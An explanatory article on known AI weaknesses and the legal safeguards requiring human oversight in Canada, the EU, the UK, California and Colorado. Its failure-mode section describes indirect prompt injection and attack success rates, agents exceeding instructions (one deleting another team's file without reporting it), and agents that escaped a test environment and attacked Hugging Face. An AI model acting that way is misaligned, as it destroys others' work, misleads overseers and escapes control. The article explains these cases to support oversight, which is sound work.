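# Policy safeguards and human intervention for AI systems with known weaknesses

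## Which weaknesses are known, and what kinds of safeguard answer them?

Policy safeguards for artificial intelligence (AI) are the rules, technical limits and procedures that governments and organisations use to try to prevent AI systems from failing, or to reduce the harm when they do. Some safeguards involve a person in the decision. Others require a system to be tested before use, or require the company behind it to report an accident and suspend operations. They apply to software that ranks job applicants, reads medical scans, steers cars and answers questions, and increasingly to AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a company's files to carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction.

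A failure mode is a specific, recurring way in which a system goes wrong. Engineers use the term because the remedy depends on the failure mode. A valve that sticks open needs different protection from one that sticks shut. The same is true of AI. Looking up every citation will expose a court case that a chatbot invented, but it will not stop a hiring tool from marking down applicants with certain names.

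Better models have reduced many of these failures but not ended them. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* is a law firm's summary of the latest annual research review written for governments by an international panel of experts. It lists fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice among the current problems. No combination of existing methods eliminates them entirely.

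### Five failure modes

Invented facts are the most familiar weakness. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next, so they can produce a correctly formatted citation, with a case name, court and page number, for a judgment that no court ever gave. In October 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered an attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered such citations in his filings, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case.

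A second person does not always help. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which the court itself discovered false authorities in a brief, and a magistrate judge found that three attorneys had broken the rules of professional conduct. One of them, the local counsel, said the filing had reached him at the last minute. Still, invented sources are easier to verify than most AI errors, since a citation either leads to a real document or does not. (A model can also misdescribe a real case, and finding that out means reading it.)

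Inconsistent answers are harder to notice. A system may answer a question correctly today and wrongly tomorrow, or get it right in one wording and wrong in another. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this, built at Google. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with one original and three close variants that might change the names or rearrange the objects. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

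On a single try, the usual way of scoring, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which means sixteen correct answers. The average for the same five models fell to 86%. If a model gives c correct answers in six tries at a question, the chance that four tries picked from those six are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to pick four items from n. Five correct answers out of six make 83% on a single try, but only 5/15, or 33%, when all four picks must be correct. The family score is the product of the results for its four questions, so one such question lowers it to 33% even if the model never misses the other three. Small differences between models grow in the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on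 single tries and by 29.4 on consistency.

About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image. People did best on the picture questions, which suggests that a human checker is most useful there. A second AI model may be a weaker check than it looks, because models from different companies often fail on the same question. In one family of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models also do not reliably signal doubt when they are wrong. On the questions they failed, OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives 7% of the time, Google's 14% and Anthropic's 39%.

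These rates do not describe everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. People working without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but nobody measured how they would do over sixteen tries.

Bias here means treating people differently because of a trait, such as race or sex, that should not count. Economists test employers for it by sending out matched applications that differ in the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this method to 14 language models, with 24,024 paired postings per model for race, and found that the direction of the bias had reversed between model generations. An audit of an old version therefore doesn't reliably show how its successor will behave, and a correction designed for the old bias could make the new one worse.

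The experiment has to be that large to detect a small gap. Suppose a tool invites 25% of applicants with one kind of name and 23% of applicants with another. With 100 people in each group, chance alone typically shifts the difference by about 6 percentage points, so the gap can't be distinguished from chance. With 24,024 in each group, chance shifts it by about 0.4 points, and the gap is clear. A manager who reads applications one at a time could work conscientiously for years without noticing it.

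Attackers can manipulate an AI system through hostile inputs. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, a web page or a file, and an agent that processes the material follows them without the user's knowledge. This weakness is basic to the technology because the user's request and the outside material both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which of them has authority.

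The risk from prompt injection depends on how many times an attacker can try. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each attempt has the same independent chance, an attacker is more likely than not to have succeeded after 8 tries at the higher rate and after about 140 at the lower one, and a program can send 140 emails in seconds. Newer models have since replaced both, but the same calculation applies. Some attack strategies also worked on several model families, so a single strategy can threaten many products.

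Agents' tendency to cheat or exceed their instructions is the newest of the five weaknesses. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as going outside the scope of a task or taking an action the rules explicitly prohibit. This definition does not depend on intent. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It tests agents from 20 models on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and scores each model by the average share of runs in which its agent cheated. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported the highest, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

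In one scenario, an agent cheated when assigned to free space in a storage area that several software teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Anyone who checked only the free space would have called the job a success. Outside these tests, OpenAI agents broke out of a closed test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

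The exact scores should be treated with some caution. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but the margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. Still, the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too wide for these doubts to matter. A good score on one failure mode also doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, well behind the leaders, yet Faisal reports that the newest Gemini models were among the strongest against prompt injection.

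### Before use, at the moment of decision, after harm

Safeguards differ in when they act, and the timing largely determines which failures they can reach.

The main safeguard before use is the deployment checkpoint, which bars a system from use, or from wider use, until it meets a stated condition, such as a score on a consistency test or an audit of its hiring recommendations. The checkpoint can bind the developer (the organisation that builds the system or puts it on the market) or the deployer (the organisation that uses it in its own work, such as an employer or a hospital). Testing at this stage can cover thousands of cases while nobody's job or health is at stake. However, testers can't anticipate every problem, and systems change after the test.

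Some safeguards check each decision as it is made. A person may have to approve the output, or software may block a forbidden action, such as a payment above a set amount. These checks can catch problems that no tester foresaw, but they usually have to be quick and are based on a single case.

Safeguards that apply after harm include appeals, incident reports, orders to withdraw a system, fines and damages. The New York judge's order is an example, since it compensated the lawyers who had done the checking that the attorney had not. These safeguards depend on someone noticing the harm. A lawyer can look up an opponent's citations, but a rejected job applicant rarely learns how the same software scored everyone else. When people report failures, developers can test the next version for each one, which protects other people as well.

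### A person in, on or over the loop

Many rules call for "human oversight", which covers at least three different jobs. A bank might receive 10,000 loan applications a month and use an AI system to assess them. One applicant, a self-employed decorator, earns 4,000 a month. The system misreads this figure as 400 on her scanned bank statement and marks her application for refusal.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. A loan officer opens the decorator's file, compares the statement with the figure on the screen and corrects it. At five minutes per file, this takes about 830 hours a month, which is full-time work for five people. The bank will be under some pressure to speed this up, and a hurried officer is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report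 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. The letters go out automatically, and the officer watches a screen of refusal rates and alerts. If the scanner has misread every statement since morning, the refusal rate jumps and she can halt the process. She will probably miss the decorator's single refusal, unless the bank has set up an alert for, say, incomes that differ tenfold from the previous year's.

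A human over the loop oversees the system as a whole rather than single decisions. At the bank, a committee sets the system's goals and limits, such as the largest loan it may decide alone, and reviews its overall performance every few months. The committee will never hear of the decorator unless she appeals, but it is the only one of the three that would discover that the system approves women slightly less often than men with the same finances.

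A bank can fill all three positions at once, and probably should for a high-stakes product. A law that requires only "a human in the loop" ensures that an officer reviews individual files, but not that a committee reviews the statistics.

### Matching the safeguard to the failure

The best protection against hostile inputs and cheating agents is often to limit what the system can do. Some prompt injections still succeed, so a careful deployer assumes that an attack will eventually work and requires approval before the agent can send money or delete shared files. Deployers also need a record of the agent's actions to detect cheating, because the finished result can look good.

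| Failure mode | Safeguard most suited to it | When it acts | Safeguard that would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Looking up every citation and figure in its original source | At the moment of decision | A read-through for plausibility: an invented case reads like a real one |
| Inconsistent answers | Repeated tests with reworded versions of the same task | Before use | A demonstration or a single-try score: one success says little about the next attempt |
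| Bias | An audit that compares outcomes between groups over thousands of cases, repeated for each new version | Before use, then at intervals | A reviewer of single decisions, who can catch one absurd answer but cannot see a gap of two percentage points |
| Manipulation by hostile inputs | Limits on what the agent may do, with human approval for payments, deletions and outgoing messages | At the moment of decision | An accuracy test on ordinary material, which contains no attacks |
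| Agents that cheat or exceed their instructions | Restricted permissions, and a monitor that checks the log of actions | At the moment of decision | An inspection of the finished result: the space is free, and the other team's file is gone |

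## When does the law require a human to be involved?

No general rule requires a person to take part whenever an AI system affects someone's life. Lawmakers have required it for particular uses, in four forms. In Canada, a federal official must make the final decision in the most serious cases. In the European Union (EU), a person will have to be able to override or stop software that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers. People in the EU and the UK can usually ask for a person to review an important decision that a machine made about them. In New York and California, companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner, must refer users who talk about suicide to a crisis service.

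An organisation can meet one legal requirement for human involvement and violate another. Suppose a bank's software sends out loan refusals while an officer monitors it and can halt the letters. The bank may well meet the EU's requirement that a person be able to stop the system, but it may still violate EU data-protection law, which restricts refusals that no person has considered.

### A person makes the decision

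Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments. It covers software that makes, or helps an official make, an administrative decision about a person or business, such as whether to grant a benefit or permit. Before using such software, the department fills in a questionnaire about the system, its data and the people it affects. The answers give a score between 0% and 100%, and each quarter of that range is an impact level. At levels I and II, where any harm is likely to be modest and reversible, the software may decide alone. At levels III and IV, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse, a human must make the final decision.

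Precautions can lower a system's level. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for measures such as consultation and data-quality checks, the system's score falls by 15%. A system at 58% would then drop to about 49%, from level III to level II, and no official would have to decide its cases. The reduction is defensible, since good data may prevent more errors than a hurried official would catch, but it depends on the department's own answers about its system.

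A human decision-maker is best placed to catch mistakes that show up in a single file, such as an invented fact or a misread document. Bias is rarely visible in one file, and the directive separately requires departments to test their data for it before launch.

### A person can override or stop the system

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to what people use them for. Systems with certain listed uses count as high-risk and carry extra duties. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring, CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples.

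Article 14 sets out the duties on human oversight in five paragraphs (official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*). Most of these duties fall on the provider, the EU's term for the developer.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. A provider can't meet this duty only by advising customers to check the results. If loan software shows an officer only the word "refuse", she has no information to check it against.

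Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The paragraph covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and gives particular weight to risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight therefore supplements those requirements and does not replace them, so having a person monitor an inaccurate system would be a weak defence for its provider.

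Under paragraph 3, the oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build a measure into the product, identify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider might design loan software so that it can't send a rejection until an officer has opened the file, or instruct the bank to have a second officer review large loans.

Paragraph 4 lists five things the provider must enable the overseer to do. The examples below apply them to the bank whose system misread the decorator's income.

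| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the scanner struggles with faint print, and she notices when refusals jump |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | The screen reminds her to compare the income figure with the statement before she accepts a refusal |
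| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 62 is a probability of repayment or a rank among applicants |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She approves the decorator's loan although the system recommended refusal |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She stops all outgoing letters, and the undecided applications wait in a queue |

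Clauses (a) and (e) address failures that spread across many cases, such as a faulty scanner, an attack through hidden instructions or an AI agent that has started deleting the wrong files. Clause (d) addresses individual wrong answers. An overseer relying on these three clauses will not detect bias unless the provider also gives her figures that compare groups. Only clause (b) addresses a weakness of the overseer, and technical standards are supposed to specify what it requires in practice.

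The "safe state" requirement in clause (e) matters more for some systems than others. Pausing a queue of loan applications does little damage, but a surgical robot that loses power halfway through an incision could kill the patient.

Paragraph 4 of Article 14 applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". It concerns what the overseer is able to do and does not oblige her to examine every decision. So for most high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't require a human in the loop, and a human on the loop can be enough.

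Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives the serious consequences of an incorrect match as the reason. The two people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator.

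How much a second checker adds depends on how "separately" the two people check the match. If each wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm about one in a hundred. But if both look at the same blurred image beside the same high-confidence suggestion from the software, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and both could still confirm close to one in ten.

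The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be considered disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a large exception, because authorities in these areas are among the most likely users of the technology, and the people they misidentify have a great deal to lose.

The European Commission's *Article 26* bars police who run facial recognition on recorded footage from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output, so at least one person must find grounds beyond the match. For a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person, police must also request authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification from objective facts linked to the offence. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop the search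 and delete the data.

### The deployer's duties

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A bank officer who can see that a refusal is wrong but needs her manager's permission to reverse it would probably lack the authority. The article sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per file, and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A bank that gives each officer 30 seconds per application would not breach any numerical limit, although a regulator could argue that the officers lack the necessary support.

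Deployers must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Banks and other financial institutions are deemed to meet the monitoring duty if they follow the governance rules in financial-services law.

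When a system in one of the listed uses makes decisions about people, or helps to make them, the deployer must tell those people about its use. This makes an appeal more likely. A job applicant who doesn't know that software ranked her has no reason to ask whether it misread her CV.

### When the EU duties begin

As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14 or Article 26. Both articles were due to apply to the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

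The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Press articles that give August 2026 follow the original schedule, which the Commission still displayed in May 2026. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. The Act will apply to a system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same model for years without any of the oversight features in Article 14. This gives developers a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes, even those that would make the tool easier to oversee. Systems intended for public authorities must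 comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

The amendment also allows the Commission to limit the oversight requirements for some products where existing safety law protects people equally well. It weakened a related duty that has applied since February 2025. Under the amended Article 4, providers and deployers must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Until December 2027, this is the closest the Act comes to requiring training for the people who will oversee AI systems.

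### A person reconsiders the decision on appeal

Much of the protection Europeans have today comes from an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed how organisations use personal data since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

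Article 22 normally requires a human to be involved before such a decision is made, with three exceptions. An organisation may leave the decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can obtain human intervention after the decision, express a point of view and contest it. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

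An appeal works well against errors about an individual's circumstances. The decorator knows what she earns, so once she learns that the bank recorded 400 a month, she can correct the figure faster than a reviewer who has never met her. Appeals do much less against bias, because neither she nor the employee who hears her case can see it in a single file. They also help only the people who use them.

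The rule has a weak point because companies can divide the work so that one company's software calculates a score and another company's employee formally makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this arrangement in the SCHUFA case, named after a German credit agency.

A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data-protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she took the authority to court.

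In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on the German court's finding that the bank would turn down a consumer with too low a score in almost all cases. As the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) observed, the score counts as a decision because of this factual finding. A score that lenders treat as one consideration among many could fall outside the ruling.

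People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. The judges also reasoned that if SCHUFA had made no decision, OQ might have been unable to get this information from either company. SCHUFA would not have owed it to her, and the bank could not have supplied it, because banks generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores.

The judgment widened the meaning of "decision", although lawyers often describe it as widening the meaning of "solely automated". Nobody disputed that software had produced the score. The judges treated producing the score as the decision, so a bank employee's later involvement does not take the score outside Article 22. The same reasoning could extend to a hiring tool if recruiters almost never open the applications it ranks lowest. However, the judgment contains no percentage, so it is unclear how often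 people must depart from a score before it stops being decisive.

Credit agencies in SCHUFA's position must now qualify for one of the three exceptions. If they rely on a national law, that law must, according to the CJEU, provide for an appeal and require the agencies to use sound statistical methods, correct inaccurate data and prevent discriminatory effects. These duties can address bias that individual appeals miss.

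The Commission has proposed revising Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states seemed to agree at first, since an early compromise draft had dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

The Council, which represents the member states, settled its negotiating position on the package in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The European Parliament still had no position on 25 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Until both institutions agree on a text, the existing Article 22 remains in force.

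The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has already loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the article with provisions that have been in force since February 2026. For most automated decisions with significant effects, organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions. They may rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests, but they must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions still largely apply to decisions that use sensitive data.

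So a British bank may now refuse applicants automatically by default, and an applicant who wants a person involved has to ask for one. This works for someone like the decorator, who can see what went wrong, but less well for someone who never learns that there was anything to contest.

The British text is stricter than the wording of the GDPR in one respect. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so an employee who clicks "confirm" on every refusal doesn't count. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rested on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can further define meaningful involvement by regulation. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU gave it after the UK had left the EU. Colorado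 and California have also written rules on human review of important decisions.

### The system refers the user to human help

Companion chatbots raise a different problem, since there may be no decision for anyone to approve or contest. The chatbot's next reply may still matter a great deal to a person in distress, and models respond to distress inconsistently. A model may respond well to "I want to kill myself" but miss the same meaning in "everyone would be better off without me".

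New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, and to then refer the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 telephone line. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, imposes a similar duty and requires operators to publish their protocol. The protocol must also prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Californians injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

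Neither law requires the operator to bring a person into the conversation. The chatbot displays a telephone number or a link, and the user has to make contact. This is the weakest of the four forms of human involvement, but it can operate at any hour and across millions of conversations, more than any operator could staff with counsellors.

The hand-over also depends on software to recognise the crisis, so it can fail for the same reason as the chatbot's reply. A detector that recognises 99% of such messages would miss 1,000 in every 100,000. From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That count excludes the messages the detector missed, so a low figure could mean either that few users were in danger or that the detector missed those who were. To tell which, someone would have to test the detector with many wordings of the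 same plea, or have people read a sample of the conversations it did not flag.

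## What counts as real human review?

If a law treats a decision differently when a person takes part in it, the law has to define how much that person must do. California and Colorado have each written a definition, and both sets of rules are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. For example, a recruiter might see a candidate's AI score before she decides. In California, the tool falls outside the rules if she knows how to interpret the score, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. In Colorado, because she saw the score, the rules presume that it influenced the decision unless her employer has evidence that it didn't.

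If a tool is not covered, the rules do not require the employer to tell applicants about it, explain a rejection or offer a human review afterwards.

### California's three conditions

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares California's rules with Colorado's. California's rules are part of the state's consumer privacy law and cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. They apply only where technology substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses a system's output to make the decision "without human involvement".

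Human involvement requires a reviewer who understands what the output means and how to use it, examines it alongside everything else relevant to the case, and has the power to decide differently as a result. As under UK law, clicking "confirm" on every recommendation is not enough.

A business is the first to judge whether its own reviewers meet the conditions. If it decides they do, it sends no notice, and nobody outside the company is likely to question the decision.

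Many smaller businesses are exempt because the rules apply only to companies that have annual revenue of about $28 million or more, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn over half their revenue from selling or sharing that information. Colorado's law has no size threshold and also applies to nonprofits.

### Colorado's presumption

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, replaced a 2024 AI law that never took effect. It covers the same five areas as California's rules, plus insurance and essential government services. It also covers some decisions about prices and terms, such as a security deposit so high that the tenant can't take the flat.

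The Act applies to technology that "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The Act doesn't cover clerical uses or tools used solely to summarise, translate or organise information for human review. A program that only condenses a CV into a paragraph would probably fall outside the Act, but the Act might cover it if it also gave the candidate a score, such as "7 out of 10".

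Proving that a score affected an outcome is hard because nobody can observe what the manager would have decided without it, and the employer holds nearly all the evidence. The state's Attorney General addressed this problem in rules adopted on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text of Rule 6.2, which presumes material influence if a tool produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision.

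The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. The rule lists evidence that the person independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI output, had the time reasonably necessary for that review, had the authority to carry it out and had expertise in the subject. A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence. The presumption applies only to whether the tool falls under the Act, not to whether the employer discriminated.

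### Two hiring managers

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reads work samples, interviews each candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies to her because she saw the score while deciding, but she can probably rebut it "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". A second manager hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, so his employer cannot rebut the presumption.

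| Evidence | Ruth | Daniel | Does California's test ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent analysis of other substantial information | Her notes on the work samples and interviews | None | Yes, though the information need only be "relevant" |
| Enough time | Calendar entries for the interviews | He may have had the time, but he didn't use it for a review | Not expressly |
| Expertise | She has done the job herself, or managed people who do it | Possibly the same as Ruth's | It asks instead whether the manager can interpret the AI output |
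| Authority | She can hire someone with a lower score | Possibly the same as Ruth's | Yes |
| A decision against the output | She hired the candidate whom the tool ranked fourth | None in this case | No |

The table fills in details that the official example leaves open. It also shows why Daniel's authority and expertise aren't enough to make his review count as real human review. He may be the best-qualified manager in the company, but he didn't use his qualifications.

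Poor records could still leave Ruth's employer unable to prove that her review was real. If the Attorney General asks about the decision a year later, after Ruth has left the company, her successor may find the scores in the hiring software but no interview notes. The Act requires deployers to keep, for at least three years, the records they need to demonstrate compliance.

Under California's test, the rules don't cover Ruth's tool if she understands what the score means. If she thinks it measures programming skill when it measures how closely a CV resembles those of current employees, she fails the first condition. On a literal reading, the rules would then cover the tool even though she interviewed everyone. Daniel fails the second condition because he analysed no other information.

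California and Colorado therefore reach similar conclusions about the clearest cases. They are more likely to differ over a manager who behaves like Daniel but first opens the top candidate's CV for a minute. In California, his employer could argue that he analysed other relevant information. In Colorado, the employer would need to show that the CV counted as substantial information and that a minute was long enough to review it.

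Both tests also have to be applied at the right stage. The first draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, from August 2026, describes an employer whose software chooses 10 of 87 applicants for interview. A manager might interview those ten as carefully as Ruth did, but her notes would not be evidence that a human had reviewed the other 77, whom the software had already rejected.

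### After a rejection

If a tool materially influenced a rejection in Colorado, the employer has 30 days to send a plain-language explanation of the decision and the tool's part in it. According to Staney, the employer has 15 days to answer a request for more information. If the applicant asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45.

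Suppose Daniel's company rejects a candidate on 1 March. It must give her its disclosure by 31 March. If she asks for a review on 5 April, the company must confirm by 15 April and give her an answer by 20 May, 80 days after the rejection. By then somebody else will probably have the job. Under the August draft, deployers were to suspend the original decision during the review "where possible". A landlord can often do that by letting a tenant stay for a few more weeks, but an employer would have to leave a post empty.

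Employers may find this disclosure hard to produce. The August draft required them to give the principal reasons for an outcome and, if a score was among those reasons, the score itself. Citing "internal standards" wasn't enough. In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the law firm Fisher Phillips warned employers that they would be unable to use a tool whose vendor couldn't supply the principal reasons behind an individual result. This gives developers a commercial reason to build systems whose outputs they can explain.

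The Act defines the later review more fully than it defines a person's part in the original decision. A "meaningful human review" requires a trained person with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the available, relevant primary evidence, such as the work samples themselves, and must have enough information to understand the tool's purpose, limitations, types of input and main factors. The Act also tries to prohibit automation bias directly by requiring that the reviewer not "default to the system output".

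The August draft added protections for the reviewer's independence. Where feasible, she should be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Senior managers must not steer her, and the company must shield her from retaliation. Her answer to the applicant must give reasons specific to the evidence, and the company must record when she did the review, what information she had and why she decided as she did. The Department revised the draft before adopting it, so the final wording of these provisions may differ.

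Staney reports that the adopted rules also bar AI from assisting in the review. A second system's recommendation could bring back the automation bias that the review is supposed to correct. However, the August draft barred "ADMT" (automated decision-making technology), which the Act defines to exclude tools that only summarise or translate for human review. Under that wording, a reviewer might still be able to rely on an AI summary of a long file, and she would not know if it omitted the only document that helped the applicant.

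A review doesn't always have to start from the evidence. In one of the August draft's examples, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer finds that the software worked correctly and that the customer's credit score was below the shop's threshold, so she can confirm the refusal without going further. In another example, software recommends against renewing a tenant's lease because of rule violations, but its data don't show that an investigation had cleared him of some of them. The reviewer has to consider the tenant's new evidence, because checking the software would only produce the same answer from the same incomplete data.

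The Act grants the right to a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft listed seven factors for judging this, including the harm to the person, the cost of the review and the size of the company, and put the burden of proof on the deployer. It presumed that a review was reasonable where the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need, such as housing. A rejected job applicant would have had to rely on the seven factors instead.

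In California, businesses can either let people opt out of the automated process in advance or offer an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. But an employer doesn't have to offer either for a tool it uses solely to assess a candidate's ability to do the job, provided that the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Daniel's company might therefore have to give notice of its ranking tool in California without having to offer a human appeal.

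### Whether Colorado can enforce its rules

Colorado's law still takes effect on 1 January, but the state can't enforce it for now. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to challenge the law that Senate Bill 26-189 replaced. A court order in that case has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. As of 3 December, Staney described the Attorney General's rules as adopted but not yet final.

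Lenders have as much reason as employers to follow the case. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, so the rules can affect borrowers long after a bank approves the loan.

Even after the pause, a rejected applicant will depend heavily on the Attorney General. Only his office can enforce the Act, which gives individuals no new right to sue, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation. In October the Department said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. A company that reviews applications carelessly, but not deliberately, may therefore face little risk of enforcement at first.

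### What each approach rewards

An exemption for human involvement gives companies a reason to employ nominal reviewers. To stay outside California's rules, a company could give its recruiters a short course on interpreting scores, write authority to overrule the scores into their job description, and have them tick a box saying "I have considered other relevant information". The course and the job description are cheap and easy for an inspector to verify. Analyzing the relevant information is expensive, and a ticked box is almost no evidence that a recruiter did it.

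Colorado's presumption makes the box less useful, but it gives companies a reason to keep records, which takes time. If a manager spends ten minutes documenting her review of each of the 77 applicants who didn't get an interview, that comes to nearly 13 hours for one vacancy. The company could instead accept that its tool falls under the Act, let the software turn those applicants away, send the disclosures and review only the cases of people who ask. If five ask and each review takes an hour, the company spends five hours on human review instead of 13 on notes, and the other 72 applicants get no human review. Colorado's Act allows this, but Article 22 of the GDPR generally would not.

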